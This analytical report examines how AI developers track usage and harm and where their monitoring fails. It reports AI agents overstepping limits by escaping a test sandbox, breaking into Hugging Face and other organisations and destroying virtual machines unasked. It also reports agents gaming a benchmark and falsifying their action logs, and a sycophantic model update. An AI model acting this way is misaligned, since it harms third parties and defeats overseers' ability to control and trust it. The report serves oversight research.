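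The evidence can also leave out people who opt out of sharing their conversations, as OpenAI's deployment simulations did. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers send the developer no records, so the developer can't estimate from its own logs how many of them there are or whether they use the model for the same things as everyone else.

Some work use appears in consumer records. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks in the company's consumer data for the first quarter of 2026. If some of this comes from clinicians using personal accounts, their employers' monitoring probably misses it.

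### Tools that let agents act

In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen argued in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that companies were deploying agents faster than they could build systems to monitor them. As evidence, they reported that "action" tools had risen from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026. An action tool lets an agent change something, for instance by editing a file or sending a payment, while a perception tool only lets it read.

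The figure comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) and measures downloads. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model classified each tool as a perception, reasoning or action tool, and human experts agreed with its labels 81% of the time. Developers bundle these tools into packages called servers, and Stein found download counts for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers.

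A download shows that someone installed a server, but not what the agent did with it, so Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool in the package. If a server has eight tools for clicking and typing in a web browser and two for reading pages, one installation adds eight uses to the action count and two to the perception count, even if the agent only reads pages. The rise from 27% to 65% could therefore partly reflect the popularity of servers that bundle many action tools. This is plausible because browser and computer-control tools drove much of the increase.

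Installation counts can also overstate use when a coding agent starts on a new virtual machine and downloads the same server again. They understate it when companies keep private copies or connect to a server over the internet. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

It's still reasonable to conclude that far more agents can now change things, but not that 65% of what agents do is action. Downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Even if the action share had stayed at 27%, that would mean almost 4 million downloads of action tools by the method's count. Among servers published by registered companies, the action share rose from 21% to 71%.

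Software and IT servers made up 90% of downloads. Stein found a share of 80% in a second registry, which counts uses as well as installations, so the download data seem to lean somewhat towards developers. Finance is smaller but growing fast. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Few tools in other high-stakes fields supported the most consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

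Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's records, this one isn't limited to a single company's models, and it can include agents that run on someone's own computer. A tool built to transfer cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent can use a mouse-clicking tool to order groceries or empty a bank account. As agents rely more on general tools, a list of installed tools will probably become less useful for deciding which actions to test.

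### A small share of a very large number

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies:

$$0.0007 \times 800{,}000{,}000 = 560{,}000 \text{ people a week}$$

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which comes to 1.2 million people. The two groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice.

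The multiplication is easy, but the share itself is very uncertain. If OpenAI had examined 100,000 users (a number invented for this example) and flagged 70, chance alone would give a 95% range of roughly 430,000 to 690,000 people. Errors in detection could matter much more. When a condition is this rare, a tiny rate of false alarms among everyone else can produce a large part of the total. If the detector's error rates were known, the true share would be:

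$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

These are the results for a flagged share of 0.07% and several invented error rates:

| Real cases that the detector catches | Other users it wrongly flags | People affected each week |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 560,000 |
| 50% | None | 1,120,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 5,000 | 500,000 |
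| 80% | 1 in 2,000 | 200,000 |

A detector that wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000 would be excellent for most purposes, but here most of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers a lot.

The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these emergencies or handled them badly. To estimate harm, a developer needs to know how often the model responds badly to such users. If it responded badly to 5% of the 560,000, that would be 28,000 people a week. Multiplying by 52 wouldn't give the number of people affected in a year, because many of them may return week after week.

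Even the lowest number in the table is large enough to justify dedicated tests. A tester who samples ordinary conversations would rarely come across these users, and a developer that ranks topics by share of traffic would put their topics near the bottom. OpenAI's researchers called the 1.9% of conversations about relationships and feelings "fairly small", which is a fair description of how people use the product but a poor guide to how many people talk to ChatGPT about these subjects. If every user had 50 conversations a week and one was about their feelings, the topic would make up 2% of conversations and involve every user.

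### How incident databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, usually published articles about something that went wrong. Editors review them and group reports of the same event into a single incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to gather news articles, then pick out and classify those that seem to describe AI incidents or hazards. The software can process far more stories than human editors, who can question whether a story makes sense. Both sources mostly cover events that a journalist has written about.

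Many harms never reach an incident database. The person affected has to realise that something went wrong and that AI was involved, which someone turned down for a job may never learn. A journalist then has to hear about it and find it newsworthy. Finally, the database's editors or software have to find the article, which is less likely if it is in a language they don't cover well.

Differences in news coverage and in what a database collects multiply. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI systems harm 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Swahili speakers in the same way. Journalists report one in 50 of the English cases and one in 100 of the Swahili ones, and the database includes 80% of the reported English cases and 20% of the reported Swahili ones. It would then contain 16 English cases and 2 Swahili ones, eight times as many in English, although the same number of people were harmed in each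 group. A developer therefore shouldn't read a lack of reports from a country as a sign that its products are safe there.

It is unclear how much incident databases over-represent harms in English-speaking countries. Gaikwad writes that they do, and cites *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a study of news coverage by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). That study didn't measure incident databases, and because it analysed only articles in English, it can't compare English coverage with coverage in other languages. Gaikwad's claim is plausible given how the databases work, but the study doesn't establish it.

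### What the news covers

Allaham and colleagues studied which AI risks news outlets emphasise in different parts of the world. They searched for 41 AI-related keywords and found about 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only articles from national outlets with a political bias rating, and could not download some of those because of paywalls and broken links. This left 42,853 articles from 27 countries, about 3.5% of the original set.

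GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised the negative ones. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The model was unreliable on some categories, so the researchers reported only the six in which it had found at least 70% of the examples that the humans had. An article could count towards more than one:

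| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, political manipulation, economic instability |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, emotional harm, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual abuse material, hate speech, help with weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Loss of control over AI, human extinction |
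| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, mining |

The categories ranked in much the same order in all six regions. Societal risks came first in each, from 43.0% of articles in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa. The clearest regional difference was in content safety, which appeared in 15.6% of Middle Eastern articles, nearly twice the global share. The similarity across regions may reflect the habits of English-language journalism more than conditions in the world. Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared news values and the technology industry's influence may push English-language outlets towards the same stories. Their sample had no articles from Latin America.

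These percentages measure attention to risks, not the number of incidents. An article warning that AI could take people's jobs counts the same as one about workers who have already lost theirs. A category may also be missing from the table even if journalists covered it. The researchers dropped faults in the operation of AI systems, for instance, because GPT-4o couldn't identify them reliably enough.

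The study is more useful for finding missing categories than for ranking known ones. The researchers began with a list of risks that other researchers had compiled from eight government and 16 company policies. Reading the summaries, they had to add 16 categories, including over-reliance on AI, mental and emotional harm, and disruption of services. So even a skewed set of news reports can extend a list based on government and company policies, although the additions depend on what English-language journalists chose to cover.

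### What a developer's own investigators find

A developer can find misuse that never reaches the news. When Anthropic first used Clio for safety work, it turned off some of Clio's privacy steps so that authorised staff could trace suspicious groups of conversations back to accounts. They found a network of automated accounts generating text to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, and the abuse was visible only when Clio grouped similar conversations.

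Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes much more serious cases in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train another model). In one case, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt any that had been detected. In another, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers.

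Journalists might have learned of few of these operations if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them. But Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical of misuse, so counting them by area would mostly show what its investigators found interesting.

Anthropic also reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and points to their safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers may also have had less access to these models, or Anthropic may have missed something. Tamkin and colleagues say more generally that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't suited to finding a single extreme case.

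Attackers can also work where Anthropic can't monitor them. According to the threat report, publicly available software now reproduces much of the machinery for automated attacks. If someone runs such software with an open-weight model on their own computer, nothing appears in Anthropic's records. Stolen credentials also partly hide attackers. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key seem to come from a legitimate customer, so a monitor has to recognise the attack from the requests themselves.

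A threat report also covers customers' use, since its investigators look for outsiders misusing Claude. Finding no misuse wouldn't show whether Anthropic's own agents had broken into a system during a test, or whether a contractor platform had been running without its biological classifiers.

### Use, harm and testing compared

Ideally, a developer could compare where AI systems are used with where harm is reported and where testing is done, and look for mismatches. The published data allow only a rough comparison. The last column repeats the paper count by Strauss and colleagues as a proxy for testing.

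| Area | Use | Reported harm | Company research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 36% of Claude.ai use and 52% of Claude API use, November 2025 (Stein) | No reliable share for system faults | No separate topic |
| Feelings and relationships | 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations (The Nightly) | 14.2% of articles mention cognitive risks (Allaham and colleagues) | 0.4% on persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour |
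| Finance | 5% of agent-server downloads, including business management and customer service (Stein) | 25.3% of articles mention economic risks (Allaham and colleagues) | 0.6% |

Comparing figures across a row is mostly misleading because the categories don't match. In the second row, emotional harm seems to get seven times as much attention in the news as its share of use would suggest, and a fraction of that in research, but "cognitive risks" also includes students who rely on AI too much and artists who fear for human creativity. The problem is worse in the finance row, where economic risks in the news include job losses and unstable markets. The 25.3% is therefore almost no help to a team testing whether an agent might pay the wrong person.

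Estimates of how people use even one company's product depend on the method. The 36% figure for software on Claude.ai comes from matching tasks to occupations. When Anthropic sorted its chat and Cowork conversations by output, only about a sixth produced code or other technical work. Programmers moving to Claude Code and the API between the two studies may explain part of the difference. The categories also contribute, since a programmer who asks why a function fails may get an explanation and no code.

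A complete lack of research on a known use is more informative here than a ratio of research to use, because it shows a gap even when we don't know how common the use is. For example, Strauss and colleagues' sample contained no papers on chatbot relationships or addiction. That is good evidence of a gap in published research whatever the true share of such conversations, since people were already talking to chatbots about their feelings and journalists were writing about emotional harm. Similarly, the number of payment tools for agents has grown more than thirtyfold since January 2025, so tests of financial agents designed before then probably need revision even if finance is still a small part of use.

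A developer could make a much better comparison privately. It could run one classifier over its users' conversations, its test prompts and the complaints it receives, then look for categories that are common in the conversations or complaints but rare in the test prompts. Clio's low cost suggests that money wouldn't be the obstacle. It would be harder to obtain records from surfaces where the developer keeps none.

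## Incidents on surfaces that were not being watched

Usage records contain the least information about places without ordinary users, such as test environments and contractor platforms. Between May 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had failures in such places, and some went on for months before anyone noticed. Useful points of comparison between the cases are where the model was running, what monitoring should have covered it, who noticed the problem, how long that took and what harm investigators found.

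### Anthropic's contractor platforms

Anthropic uses outside vendors to hire people who talk to its models and rate the answers. In May 2025 it began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms these workers used. The Next Web, drawing on Anthropic's August risk report, says roughly 50,000 people had access and had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

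Anthropic already listed biological weapons as a catastrophic risk, but in its February risk report, published during the lapse, it did not consider the contractor platforms a source of risk. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging on those platforms. Reviewers therefore received no record of the traffic and could have found misuse only by going back to the raw transcripts.

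The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the workers. Many vendors' checks could not have stopped even someone seeking known biological weapons, the less demanding of the two biological threats Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, go through every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

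| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not stated |
| Other deliberate red teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful ends. This is fairly good evidence about the 62, but weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no clear misuse in 30 transcripts is consistent with misuse in up to 10% of the rest, or about 35 of the 348 that nobody read. Misuse is also hard to recognise in red-teaming transcripts, because red teamers ask for dangerous information as part of their job. The whole result also depends on how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 missed.

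Anthropic thinks the lapse is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That seems reasonable, and it makes the lapse a near miss rather than an incident. But Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and warned of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Their access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, so almost all of the exposure came before the company knew. Anthropic says that nobody took model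 weights or reached customer data.

It is less clear who first noticed the missing classifiers. That lapse also ended in April, but The Next Web doesn't connect it with the tip.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 started in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models worked in a sandbox that OpenAI meant to keep separate from the internet. They ran without the usual cyber safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full ability. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, in a test configuration that customers don't use.

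OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misalignment, but it used them mainly on internal coding rather than research work of the kind involved in the Hugging Face breach. Security software covered the research environment and raised alerts before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

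The main events took two weeks:

- 8 July: agents in the evaluations reach the public internet.
- 11–13 July: agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses a security incident.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident has affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: security software alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. About five and a half hours later, staff begin stopping the evaluation.
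- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably involved and tells Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) publicly discloses the incident.

The alert on 19 July came just over eight days after the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems, and six days after the intrusion ended. Agents in other evaluation runs triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and it had no direct connection to Hugging Face.

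OpenAI then needed help from the victim, Hugging Face, to connect the two events. Hugging Face had noticed the attack first and had evidence that OpenAI lacked. The blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's later report specifies that Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials and that its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

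OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of the company's computers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for services such as Hugging Face's VPN and messaging platform, and copied some users' private data. They stored material in an account at another, unnamed company, and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, but on 19 July the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's internal systems.

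OpenAI also had trouble finding every place where the research model was running. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used that family of models, but six days later the company found another version receiving a little traffic. A company that can miss a running model while searching for it can easily leave one out of a coverage figure.

### What outside investigators could confirm

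Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700, at most a few percent of all the agents, later joined the attack.

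METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal the test answers, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark scored its results. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, which neither OpenAI nor the benchmark's creators had planned. On either account, the agents broke into another company to do well on a test. OpenAI was running that test to measure a different danger, the harm people might do by misusing the model.

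Even light monitoring might have caught the attack. If each of the 700 agents produced one transcript and OpenAI had reviewed a random 0.2% of all transcripts, the chance of picking at least one of the 700 would have been about 75%. A reviewer would probably have understood what the transcript showed, because METR found agents acknowledging in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

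OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made that estimate after learning what the misbehaviour looked like. Some of the agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors receive. The two findings may concern different runs or different copies of the logs, so they don't necessarily conflict.

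METR's investigation supports OpenAI's account of the scale of the breach, but it didn't check how OpenAI detected the breach or what happened to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR mostly studied events from 7 to 13 July. It relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. It also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The account of how slowly OpenAI noticed the breach therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to exaggerate the delay.

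### Anthropic's cyber evaluations

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cyber evaluations for similar behaviour. It found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The earliest incident had therefore gone unnoticed for roughly three or four months.

These tests ran in third parties' environments, according to Anthropic. Responsibility was therefore divided much as it is between a model's developer and the company that deploys it. The testing partner controls the network, and the developer knows the model and decides which safeguards to remove. Either could reasonably have expected the other to check that the test was closed off from the internet. Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to commit to a set of practices.

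According to thezvi, the models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. He uses the episode to challenge Anthropic's argument that its automated monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model, since the search happened only because of another company's disclosure. Anthropic could reply that its regular monitoring covers internal agents, so the problem was a gap in coverage, not a faulty monitor. But to support the claim that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, the monitoring has to cover every place the models run, and it did not cover these tests.

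A small sample would probably have missed the three break-ins. If each appeared in a single transcript, a random 0.2% sample would have had only a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Anthropic would have needed to check nearly every transcript to catch three isolated break-ins, whereas monitoring even a tiny part of OpenAI's evaluations might have revealed hundreds of cooperating agents.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about models in cyber evaluations, but said its own arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi agrees with the higher rating because he thinks those arguments are too uncertain.

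### The cases side by side

In a fourth case, also at OpenAI, the company's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August, between one and three months later. The access came before the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI learned of the access at least twelve days after it had connected its agents with that breach.

| Case | Where the model was running | What should have been watching | Who noticed | Time before the developer knew | Harm found |
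|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: missing biological classifiers | Contractor platforms | Biological classifiers and their logs | Unclear | Up to 11 months | No clear misuse |
| Anthropic: misuse of an API key | Access through contractors | Access controls and biological classifiers | Someone outside the company | Several weeks | Unauthorised use of models |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Internal cyber evaluations | Misalignment monitors | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days from the first leak | Stolen code, data and credentials |
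| Anthropic: three organisations | Partners' cyber evaluations | Review of evaluation transcripts | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 3–4 months for the earliest | Break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI: Medicare | – | – | – | 1–3 months | Access to the portal |

The length of a lapse does not reliably indicate how much harm it does. The longest one in the table produced no clear misuse, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed less than a week. The Next Web still considers the missing biological classifiers the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's August report. That ranking is defensible on potential harm, since a biological attack could kill far more people than a data breach, but the Hugging Face attack would rank first on known harm.

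In the incidents where it is clear how the problem was discovered, the discovery never came from the monitor designed for that harm. Anthropic learned of one incident from an outside tip and of a second from another company's disclosure. OpenAI found one through an alert about a different attack. These discoveries depended partly on luck, and a less visible failure might not have led to a tip or a victim's complaint.

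### Whether the gaps share a location

The three cases with a known setting all occurred in test environments, partner sites or contractor platforms. They are not enough to conclude that developers should move their monitoring there. The Medicare case can't yet be added to the pattern, because we know which portal the agents reached but not where they were running.

Three cases would be weak evidence even if nobody had selected them. If half of all AI activity took place on these surfaces (a made-up figure) and serious failures were spread evenly, all three would fall there by chance one time in eight. The cases also aren't independent, because OpenAI's breach, which began in a cyber evaluation, led Anthropic to search its own cyber evaluations. If OpenAI's agents had caused trouble while doing accounting work, Anthropic might have searched different records and found different failures.

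There is also some evidence of gaps elsewhere. The August risk report, as summarized by thezvi, lists a separate instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. OpenAI found that agents in training runs had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, in work unrelated to the July breach. The gap seems to have covered research work in general, including training as well as tests, at least at OpenAI.

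Failures also happen on monitored surfaces. OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding caught GPT-5.6 Sol in a serious unauthorised action, destroying virtual machines that its user had never mentioned. A collection of failures on unwatched surfaces omits such cases, so it can't show that unwatched surfaces have more failures. It can show that failures there may continue for longer and that the developer may hear about them from someone else.

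A more limited version of the pattern still holds despite these problems. In each of the three cases, the developer already had a suitable safeguard or review method but was using it elsewhere. Anthropic ran biological classifiers on its public products, OpenAI monitored its coding agents for misalignment, and Anthropic reviewed some evaluation transcripts, but too few. Anticipating these failures didn't require a new idea about what could go wrong, so a developer could look for similar gaps by listing every place its models run and checking which safeguards are active there.

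### How far the cases can be trusted as a guide

All of these cases come from companies that chose to disclose a great deal. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. Google and Meta may have had similar lapses without finding or reporting them. Even Anthropic's disclosure is incomplete. A Claude model's review of the company's draft risk report included an objection that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Outsiders can't tell where that incident occurred or whether anyone was monitoring that surface.

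Outside investigators also affect what the public learns about incidents. METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The concern is reasonable, but it means the public record depends partly on whether companies expect disclosure to hurt them.

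METR has documented a larger set of 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, so the cases in this section aren't isolated. Some agents did things their users didn't want, while others escaped from tests or invented results. But METR could document only incidents that somebody had noticed, so sorting the 44 by surface wouldn't show which surface was the most dangerous.

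Comparing surfaces requires knowing how much activity each had, which companies rarely publish. Anthropic's evaluations are one rough exception. Three break-ins in 141,006 cases of unintended access would be about one in 47,000. With so few events, chance alone gives a 95% range from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. The count may also be incomplete, since Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. At OpenAI, about 700 of tens of thousands of agents joined the attack, but they were communicating with one another, so it makes more sense to count one large event than 700 separate ones. The two figures give almost no basis for judging which company's models are safer.

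Some of the safeguards were missing on purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating under reduced safeguards, and a test of hacking ability would be useless if a classifier blocked every attempt to hack. That is a good reason to turn off blocking, but a much weaker reason to turn off monitoring. A monitor that reads transcripts and alerts a person doesn't lower the model's score. It does use computing power, and in a cyber evaluation it is difficult to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on a real company. The need to turn off blocking doesn't justify the lost records on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because the setting that removed the blocking didn't need to remove the logging as well.

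The deliberate changes also make it hard to draw conclusions about public products from these tests. OpenAI reran its evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It reports a similar fall for Codex in preliminary experiments. If those results hold up, the same model could be far more dangerous in a test environment than in a public product. However, the results come from OpenAI's own experiments on one benchmark, and public products have many more users than tests do.

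Public products also cause harms that would never appear in a cyber evaluation, because a test agent has no user who might become emotionally dependent on it or follow its medical advice. Criminals use the public products too. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case in its threat report, but one case involved data theft from about 200 companies, many more organisations than OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are known to have broken into during their tests. A developer that moved its investigators from customer traffic to test environments might prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face but miss the next theft of that size.

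## How past warnings change where organisations look

Anthropic searched its cyber evaluations in July 2026 because OpenAI's had just gone wrong. A known failure shows people where to look and can quickly settle arguments about priorities. Researchers have studied such responses for decades, mostly in aerospace and other high-risk industries, and have found them less dependable than they seem. A serious accident can redirect an organisation's attention for a while, but a near miss may leave people less careful than before.

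### Why some warnings move attention and others don't

Managers can deal with only a few issues at a time. William Ocasio argues in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) that what they do depends on which issues reach them, and that the company's meetings, reporting lines, job descriptions and budgets determine which ones do. Suppose a developer's security team receives network alerts and its alignment team receives transcripts from coding agents. If an agent breaks into a server during a test, the security team may treat it as an ordinary fault, while the alignment team never gets the transcript. On Ocasio's view, monitoring should tend to stay where a team is already responsible for it. A warning will change that only if it reaches somebody with authority over the place where the problem occurred.

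A warning can have the wrong effect even when it reaches the right person. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft before launch. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and others that a design flaw would have ruined it if the sun hadn't happened to be in a favourable position. The manager made the same decisions in every version, and participants rated him about as highly after the near-miss as after the success.

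In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on a day with a 95% chance of a severe storm. A storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving carried a 38% risk of losing the rover. Of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, about 75% chose to drive, compared with 13% of those without that information. The researchers gave the 40% as a fact, so the earlier escapes didn't make driving any safer than stated. If the figure had been a rough guess, they would have justified some extra confidence.

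In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people took fewer precautions after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, and more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An incident report that stresses the lack of damage might therefore do less to extend monitoring than one that explains how close the agents came to causing damage.

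Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines repeated warnings. On one of the first space shuttle flights, hot gas damaged a rubber seal in a booster rocket, damage the design did not allow for. Engineers studied it, concluded that the seal still had enough margin, and approved further flights. They then took each safe return as evidence that some damage was acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and the seven people aboard Challenger died. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers mostly followed their procedures, so stricter enforcement would not have helped much. An AI developer might likewise keep recording alerts from its monitors while its staff gradually stopped acting on them.

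Serious errors redirect attention, but perhaps not for long. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found that drug companies concentrated on safety after a serious error and made fewer such errors. Over time, the companies gave more attention to innovation, and errors became more likely again. An AI developer that behaved this way would expand its monitoring after a public incident and then let it weaken during a quiet period.

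None of these studies involved an AI developer, but they suggest that a harmful public incident will do more to change where organisations monitor than a harmless internal one, even when both provide the same information.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It agreed with users too readily, and could feed their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so it had no figure to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

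Sycophancy was already a known harm. Researchers at Anthropic had published a study of it in 2023, and OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid it in its own guidelines. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its release process. This fits Ocasio's account well, since people in the company knew about the problem but that knowledge carried little weight in the release procedure.

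OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy, the failure it had just had. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a measurement. The second change is more general because it gives weight to testers' unease about problems nobody has yet named.

Related harms took longer to reach the standard tests. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm to its baseline tests for new models, and published estimates of how many users showed signs of such emergencies. OpenAI was already researching one of these harms in the spring, about six months before making it part of routine testing. By October, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT, but it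 isn't clear how much the lawsuit contributed to the change.

OpenAI's measurements have since allowed it to detect a rise in emotional reliance between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although measuring this harm did not prevent it from increasing.

### Six weeks of signals at OpenAI

OpenAI's warnings in 2026 were more technical, and some of them reached staff whose job was to respond. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach:

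- 12 May: an agent in a training run can't find a file it needs and leaves a request for it on an internal software server. Other agents begin using the server as a message board.
- 26 May: agents use the same server to reach the internet. Around this time an internal team notices both the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a security tool reports that something is scanning the research network. Responders trace the activity to agents in the ExploitGym evaluation and to the message board. On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop.
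- 5 July: after an outage, responders discover that agents have gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI takes it offline, and over two days it blocks the routes the agents had used.
- 7 July: cyber evaluations resume.
- 8 July: agents reach the internet again through a different flaw.

The response on 5 July was quick but dealt mainly with the weaknesses that agents had already exploited. OpenAI still wasn't running its misalignment monitors on these evaluations, and the new safeguards lasted about a day.

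In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) counts the 27 June alert among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI hasn't explained why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Perhaps a network scan didn't seem strange to them because agents in ExploitGym are meant to attack software. If so, they reasoned like Vaughan's engineers, who had also come to expect a certain amount of damage.

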